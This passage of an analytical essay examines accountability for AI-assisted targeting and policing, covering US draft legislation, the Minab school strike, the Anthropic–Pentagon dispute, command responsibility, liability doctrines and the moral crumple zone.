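A rule for AI-generated targets also depends on someone knowing that AI generated the target. Suppose software studies phone records and labels a man a probable courier for an armed group. An analyst writes "known courier" in a report, and three weeks later an officer reads the report and nominates the man as a target. Nobody applies the rule, because a person wrote the nomination and the approver's screen doesn't mention AI. Just Security makes the general point that a bill about the final decision may miss AI used to develop targets, study people's routines, or propose nominations. The House phrase "materially influence" could cover the phone software, but to enforce it, the Pentagon would need records that trace each claim to its origin.

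The drafts don't limit the pace of operations either. The number of targets selected on the first day of the war with Iran was reportedly ten times what staff could process before Maven. As with Lavender's list, more targets mean more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. A test that compares the software's error rate with a human operator's, as in Slotkin's waiver, would not detect that increase. The error rate may also rise, because investigators have more incidents to examine and less time to pass on what they learn from the first ones.

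According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess the likely effect on civilians before deploying an AI system. They also don't provide for investigating civilian harm to which AI contributed, and a repository of software failures does not replace either measure.

### The case for speed and flexibility

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. A mobile missile launcher may fire and move within minutes, and the people it hits are often civilians. An army that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose soldiers, or the war. Some members of Congress accept this argument too. The Coons-Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", under rigorous human oversight. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its draft bill would permit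 a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

Section 1547 of the U.S. Senate draft would send electronic intelligence directly to the units that attack high-value targets. It defines a "kill chain" as a "highly automated, long-range, rapid, and large-scale process", without mentioning a person, and calls for a demonstration within 120 days. The sections on human responsibility might still apply, but an officer who has to satisfy both would have a deadline for the demonstration and no minimum standard for the review.

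There are also reasonable arguments for flexible rules. Congress is slow to amend statutes, and a detailed rule written around the software of 2026 could soon become obsolete or forbid something safer. A review process suited to a strike on a factory would also be unworkable for an incoming missile. This difference is a strong argument for separate categories, which both drafts include. It is a weaker argument for leaving review time unspecified in every category, because a factory won't move while a strike on it is reviewed.

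AI can also make the checks themselves faster. The Pentagon says an assistant called AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, reply that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that the time saved does not show that the results are accurate. They add that if technology makes more precautions feasible, the law may require an army that has the technology to take them.

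### The Red Cross, the Political Declaration and the United Nations

The international texts mostly cover a broader range of AI than Directive 3000.09, but few of them are binding. The ICRC's 2025 submission to the UN accepts that outputs may inform a person's legal judgment but not replace it. The submission cannot make law, but it interprets humanitarian law, which binds states. A government can dispute the interpretation, but calling a tool decision support does not remove its duties under that law.

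The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, including decision support. Endorsing states say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, make systems auditable, and train the people who use or approve them to guard against automation bias. The training commitment addresses rubber-stamping more directly than anything in the Senate's definition. The declaration is not legally binding and has no means of enforcement.

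UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. The ICRC's submission was one of the replies. Resolution 80/58 continued the process a year later with informal exchanges among states in Geneva. Neither resolution is binding, and the process is still far from producing a treaty. But both resolutions cover military AI beyond autonomous weapons, which states have discussed separately for more than a decade.

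| Text | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Yes | Yes, because its duties apply whatever tools people use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon, which can revise it | Mostly only as part of a weapon |
| House and Senate drafts | Only if enacted | Yes, in part |
| ICRC submission | No, but it interprets binding law | Yes |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
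| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | No | Yes, in general terms |

The binding rules that cover decision support are therefore the old ones, which already made checking the Minab school a legal duty. They don't specify how an army should organise such a check, how many people should do it or what records it must keep. National legislation could supply that detail, so the wording of the US drafts matters.

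### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that its model Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused the restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with a competitor, OpenAI.

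The Pentagon's position has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. Wei and Shu raise much the same concern about decision sovereignty. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, and that the government was free to buy elsewhere. Buying elsewhere is different from punishing the company for its stated views, which became the main issue in one of the court cases.

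The courts have so far disagreed, ruling under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier and don't settle how it may use AI to choose targets.

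Anthropic's limit on weapons would not have covered the use of Claude in Maven, even if the company had won every point. A ban on fully autonomous weapons applies only when no person decides to attack. A commander must still approve Maven's targets, so this use complies with the limit however little the commander checks. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, argue that such red lines "set a remarkably low bar". In their view, the companies gain a reputation for responsibility while helping to build the systems that select and rank targets today.

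That criticism is fair about the effect of the limits, but it doesn't show that the companies chose them for that reason. A supplier would also struggle to enforce a stricter term, such as a ban on using its model for target nominations without independent verification, because it cannot see what analysts do on a classified network. The Pentagon could also replace the supplier. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that xAI's model Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If Congress enacted the Senate's bans, they would apply to every supplier, and no company would have to risk its contract to defend them. But the bans would not restrict decision support any more than Anthropic's limits did.

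### Testing people and software together

Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that a targeting system can operate within the law. They argue that tests should cover the model, its data, the screen, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work together. AI companies mostly test models alone, in controlled conditions, and their safety tests generally leave out military decision support and the law of war.

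A 2025 benchmark shows both the value and the limits of testing models alone. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models chose what to attack. All three sometimes chose civilian objects. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of about 3.5 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.9. An army choosing between these two models would therefore also be choosing how much risk to impose on civilians, perhaps without knowing it.

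These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform. The simulations also had no analyst to question a target or lawyer to object. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but an army can learn little from it about how many bad recommendations its own review would miss.

In a hypothetical case, a model nominates 1,000 targets, ten of whom are civilians. Analysts catch eight of the ten if they have an hour for each target, but only two if they have a minute, so they approve eight strikes on civilians instead of two. The model's score is the same in both cases, so only a test that includes the analysts and the pace of work could detect the difference.

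Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring such a test. It calls for trials in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence and for an assessment of how people and machines work together. The Senate draft's realistic testing would mainly confirm that a system functions as intended and resists interference. Maven might well pass that testing even with the Minab entry in its database.

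Testing the whole arrangement is expensive, and an exercise can't reproduce the fear and confusion of a war. The result also stops being valid when the army changes the model, cuts the staff or doubles the number of targets. An army could deal with the increase in targets by approving a system only up to the pace at which it was tested. If analysts had caught enough errors at 200 targets a day, a commander who wanted 1,000 would need either a new test or five times as many analysts.

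## Who is responsible when a machine's advice informs the decision

If a commander orders more strikes than analysts can check and one strike hits a school, the software that informed the decision can't be punished. Several people and institutions may have to answer for the strike, but under different rules, and an excuse that clears one may not clear another.

### Five kinds of responsibility

- Moral blame is what a person deserves, given what they knew, what they could have found out and how much they controlled.
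- Criminal guilt also belongs to a person. It normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, and a prosecutor must prove both beyond reasonable doubt.
- Discipline is punishment by an employer or an armed force, such as a reprimand or dismissal. Carelessness is usually enough.
- State responsibility is a state's duty to make reparation when its forces or officials break international law.
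- Civil liability is the duty of a person, company or public body to pay damages to someone it has wronged.

The United States treated discipline, criminal guilt and liability to victims as separate questions after one of its gunships attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the attack a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Commanders disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced a criminal trial. The United States gave families $6,000 for each person killed as a condolence payment, without admitting liability.

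### What a commander has to know

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this applies even when the order is not explicitly criminal, if the commander gives it while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out.

Commanders can also be guilty because they failed to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control. Additional Protocol I requires that they knew of the crime, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit one. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) also covers a military commander who "should have known", which can include one who did not try to find out.

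An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, treats command responsibility as the legal basis for holding commanders to account for AI-assisted strikes. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. Suppose a general demands 1,000 targets a day, and analysts with a minute for each approve ten civilian buildings that they honestly believe are military targets. Their mistakes are not crimes, so the general had no crime to prevent or punish. The general is most to blame for the pace but may be the hardest person to convict, because a prosecutor would then have to prove that the general personally ordered the strikes while aware of a substantial likelihood that some would be criminal.

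### Honest mistakes and reparation

An officer who sincerely believes that a school is a naval building does not intend to attack a school. Under the ICC's statute, such a mistake is a defence if it means the officer lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The belief does not strictly have to be reasonable, though judges will find it harder to accept that the officer sincerely held an absurd one.

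A state cannot rely on that defence, because its responsibility depends on whether it broke a rule. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violating the rules of war where the case demands it. The relevant rule at Minab is the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. If staff could have checked the building and did not, the state broke that rule, even if every officer was honest.

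| What happened before an attack on a school | Does the state owe reparation? | Is anyone guilty of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff made every feasible check and the evidence misled them | Not for breaking the duty to verify | No |
| Staff carelessly relied on an old database entry | Yes | Generally not |
| A commander knew of a serious risk that the building was civilian and struck without checking | Yes | Only if recklessness is enough |
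| A commander knew it was a school with no military use | Yes | Yes |

Even in the first case, the state may owe compensation if the war itself was unlawful. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for any direct loss from its invasion of Kuwait, whether or not each attack had followed the laws of war.

Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that President Trump said of Minab that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". If he is right, that rebuts an accusation in the last row of the table, but the United States could still owe reparation under the second or third row.

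Compensation is hard to collect. Foreign victims can rarely sue the United States in US courts over a combat operation, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. When Iran sued there over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, it relied partly on a friendship treaty that the United States has since ended. The United States settled the case in 1996 by paying $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

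### The UN mission's finding on Minab

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported on the strike in September 2026. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reproduces the mission's main conclusion, that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian objects.

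YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. The mission also found that the building was plainly civilian and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, the mission considered this worse than negligence, holding that the United States had been reckless and had struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

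The last step is the hardest to support from public evidence. Neither Washington nor Israel gave the mission access to personnel or answered its questions, according to Dominican Republic Post's *United Nations says US may have committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera article. The mission also wrote of what "the US" knew. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 knew that the building had changed, and senior commanders reportedly knew that many entries were old. Combining what different people knew is a fair way to judge a state, but a criminal court would need one person who knew enough, and nobody has publicly identified that person. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires.

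Reuters reported that the mission found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This conflicts with other accounts, in which sources described a building left on an old list. If planners were after a particular man, they had a better reason to hurry, but also a reason to look closely at the building that day.

Lawyers have criticised the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning without defending the strike. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify a target and thinks the mission could have argued it more fully. The writer at Opinio Juris finds the war-crimes analysis unconvincing but has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

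The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty. An attack is indiscriminate if, among other things, the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. The commanders apparently aimed a precise missile at what they took to be a specific naval building. The mission's conclusion holds if a target that nobody has properly verified does not count as a specific military objective. If the test is instead what the commanders believed, the more natural charge is an attack on a civilian object, and the prosecutor then has to overcome their mistake about what the building was.

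In November the law professors Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum published a two-part analysis. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the available evidence establishes a violation of humanitarian law, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* considers US accountability. The division is sensible because a state can break the law without any officer being guilty of a crime. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public a clear verdict straight after an attack. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still has not released the missing facts, which are mostly about what particular commanders knew.

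### Do the bypassed warnings amount to recklessness?

Recklessness means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas carelessness means failing to notice it. CNN's report that commanders bypassed notices about outdated intelligence is therefore the most important evidence so far about anyone's state of mind.

Even before that report, Marta Bo, a researcher in The Hague, had made a strong case in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thought this failure was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk. But the murals and playground were apparent only to someone who looked at a recent image,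 and an officer who never looked may have been grossly negligent without being aware of the risk. The notices help to show awareness, because commanders would have learned from them that they needed to look.

But the notices were general and did not mention the school. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders approve 200 old, unchecked entries and that 2 per cent of them are now civilian. For any one building, they can say they were 98 per cent likely to be right. But if they strike every site on the list, they should expect to hit four civilian sites, and the chance of hitting at least one is about 98 per cent. Whether they consciously took a "substantial" risk depends heavily on whether a court looks at each strike or at the decision to approve the list.

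The second approach better reflects what commanders decide when they approve targets in bulk. It would be unfair if it made every large campaign criminal, because some error is inevitable when an army strikes thousands of targets. But here commanders could easily have reduced this particular risk, because the buildings were not going to move.

A prosecutor would still need to know who read the notices and what they understood. A commander was mistaken if he thought his staff had already re-vetted the list, but reckless if he suspected that some buildings had changed use and told the staff not to check. The reported motive, "expediency", is compatible with either mistake or recklessness.

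A commander's testimony that he relied on Maven would support his claim that he sincerely believed the target was military, but it could hurt his government. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* says that relying on a single system's output for a legal assessment is unlikely to satisfy the law, so the same testimony would tend to prove that the state failed to verify the target. Bo adds that planners can choose which data such a platform uses and have it flag old entries. Failing to set it up properly could therefore breach the duty of precaution before anybody sees a recommendation.

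Even proven recklessness might not be enough for a conviction. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the ICC generally requires intent, or awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events, and its judges have read this to exclude recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. American military prosecutors could in principle bring lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough, but they brought none after Kunduz.

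### Officers, agencies and cities

People who sue police over a wrongful arrest in the United States usually do so under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against state and local officials for violating constitutional rights. The officer can claim qualified immunity, which means officials pay damages only if they violated a right so clearly established at the time that any reasonable official would have known of it.

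Courts often look for an earlier case with similar facts, which is a problem when the technology is new. If no court has ruled on an arrest based on a certain kind of alert, a judge may grant immunity without deciding whether the arrest was lawful, and the next officer can then also argue that no court has ruled on it. Judge Meredith avoided this in Osorio's case by applying an old rule, that police need probable cause, to the face match.

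In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer who obtains a warrant can still be liable if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the application did not show probable cause. An officer who deliberately or recklessly misleads the magistrate can also be liable. But the magistrate has absolute immunity for judicial acts, and the prosecutor generally has it for bringing the charge. In Porcha Woodruff's case, the people with the most power to refuse the warrant were therefore better protected from a lawsuit than the officer who requested it.

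Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if the victim shows that its own policy or custom caused the violation, or that it was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training, and not simply because it employs the officer. Cities do not get qualified immunity, so a victim who can show this may win against the city even if the officer is immune. But a city whose written rule treats matches only as leads can argue that the officer disobeyed it. The victim must then prove that officers ignored the rule so often that ignoring it was the real policy, which takes records from many other cases. State agencies are better protected than cities. The Michigan State Police, which ran the search that produced Robert Williams's photo, cannot be sued for damages under Section 1983.

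Federal officers, such as those using Mobile Fortify, are very hard to sue personally under the Constitution. A victim can instead claim compensation for false arrest from the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

Officers who lose civil rights lawsuits rarely pay the damages themselves. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers in 44 large American jurisdictions personally paid 0.02 per cent of the money that victims of civil rights violations received. Taxpayers paid nearly all the rest, as they did for Robodebt. This makes victims more likely to get their money, but it weakens the argument that officers need immunity to protect them from financial ruin. It also leaves the city to change how officers work. Detroit changed its rules because Williams's lawyers negotiated for that as well as a payment.

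### Claims against suppliers

An agency that buys faulty software can sue the supplier for breach of contract if the software fails to do what the contract promised. A person the agency arrested or bombed has no contract with the supplier, so they must usually argue that the supplier was negligent or that the product was defective.

American courts disagree about whether software is a product under product liability law. An EU directive treats it as one, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help someone who was refused a loan because of a bad credit score.

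Suppliers can also argue that the official, not the software, caused the harm. A face recognition company that labels every result "investigative lead only" can say that it warned the detective, who ignored the warning. That defence is good until the company learns that many detectives ignore the label. The misuse is then foreseeable, and a careful company might redesign the screen, for instance by showing the number of other candidates next to the match.

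Military suppliers have a further defence. David Boyle, a US Marine pilot, drowned in 1983 when his helicopter crashed into the sea and he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

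- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The government contractor defence exists to keep juries from second-guessing the government's choice of design. If the Pentagon told a company to take target locations from a certain database, and the company did so and disclosed what it knew about the risks, the defence would probably succeed. It fits a language model less well, because nobody writes precise specifications for everything the model will say. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court also held that the government has not really approved a design if it merely rubber-stamps the contractor's work. The officials who approve a design must therefore exercise much the same independent judgment that critics want from officers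 who approve a machine's targets.

Relatives of some of the Vincennes victims sued the United States and companies involved in the ship's Aegis combat system, and a federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. The families from Minab would very probably lose a case against Maven's suppliers for the same reason.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can sufficiently predict and control. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. If so, neither had enough control to be responsible, and the machine itself cannot be responsible either.

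Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If a weapon that chooses its own targets commits an atrocity, it is unfair to blame the programmers if they could not control what it learned and had disclosed that it might make mistakes. It is also unfair to blame the commander if the weapon's choice did not follow from the order, and pointless to punish the machine if it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

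Sparrow's argument about a military robot applies less directly to decision support, because a person still chooses to attack. But an officer who sees only a high score may be no better able to predict the system's errors than the robot's commander.

The usual reply is that those who choose, field and rely on a system are responsible for taking the risk, even if they could not predict the particular error. A haulage company that knows its brakes fail once in a thousand journeys cannot excuse a crash by saying it did not know on which journey they would fail. If the account of Lavender is right, the army was in that position, because it had measured a 10 per cent error rate and adopted the lists anyway. The ICRC takes the same view as a matter of law, though it accepts that these systems may make individual criminal guilt harder to establish.

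The reply is convincing for risks that people knew about or could have discovered by testing, but it doesn't cover an error that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. In that case, no one may be to blame, as when a well-maintained bridge fails from an unknown flaw. Sparrow would object that killing in war requires someone to be responsible.

Bo wrote in March that human error, not AI, was probably the key factor in the Minab case. According to published reports, staff had mislabelled the building, and many people had a chance to correct the entry. Each person contributed too little, or knew too little, to bear the whole blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and more predictable software would not solve it.

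### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who built it.

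One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made errors, but Elish argues that blaming them hides how the automation had left them with less practice and then returned control when they most needed it.

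An approver can easily end up in the same position. The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a partner country's AI recommendation at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. The commander has never met the people who studied the target and cannot fully audit the model, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no. That matters, but a commander who has no time to find a reason to refuse will seldom do so, and other people set the time limit.

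Responsibility is harder to assign when a system merges many steps into one output. Analysts once made separate judgments about the intelligence, the location and the likely harm. As the ICRC explains, a complex system may leave the user to decide only whether to trust it. The user then takes responsibility for all the judgments without having made any of them.

The idea can also excuse too much. The detective in Williams's case had months to look for other evidence and, according to the ACLU, left out facts the magistrate needed. The Israeli source said he had added 1,200 names to a tracking system on his own initiative, so he was not merely taking the blame for someone else's decision. How much blame an approver deserves depends on the time and evidence they had, and on whether they could have refused without being punished.

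### Comparing the remedies

Naming one accountable commander for each strike, as some of the 2026 bills would, stops officials from blaming one another or the software. It also gives that commander a strong reason to ask what has been checked. But if the law names a colonel who controls neither the number of targets nor the number of analysts, it creates a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they have little control over. The named commander should therefore be able to slow the strikes down.

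A general who demands 1,000 targets a day can escape responsibility because none of his analysts committed a crime. An army could address this by making it a breach of duty to order more strikes than its reviewers can check, unless the commander records why the situation required it. That exception is meant for commanders under attack, so it would not have covered the first day of a war that the United States had weeks to plan. Negligence would be enough for discipline, so nobody would have to prove that the general foresaw a war crime. Police chiefs and agency heads could have the same duty.

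Audit records support every other remedy because they can show whether a commander saw a warning, whether a city tolerated bad arrests and whether a supplier knew of a fault. Bo suggests logs that nobody can alter without detection, including blockchain-based ones. The Cove proposes a review after each AI-assisted strike that records the model, its confidence score and the evidence staff used to verify the target. Such a record would still mislead investigators if it included the analyst's click but omitted the superior's call for more targets. It should therefore include orders about pace and staffing, and someone outside the chain of command must be able to read it.

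Compensation without proof of fault would help victims fastest. Angela Lipps would have to show only that police jailed her because of a false match, not what a detective was thinking. The families in Minab would have to show that a US missile killed their children, which the United States no longer seriously disputes. Such payments could also encourage checking if they came out of the budget of whoever ordered the action. Suppose an army pays $100,000 for each civilian killed, and striking 1,000 unchecked targets would kill 50 civilians. Spending an hour checking each target, at $100 an hour, would cost $100,000. If that prevented half the deaths, the army would pay $2.5 million less in compensation.

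A rich army might still decide to pay, and the scheme would then only set prices for the harm the army does. Paying without an inquiry also leaves the outdated entry in the database, where the next planner may rely on it. A family that accepts a payment should therefore keep its claim to see the investigation.
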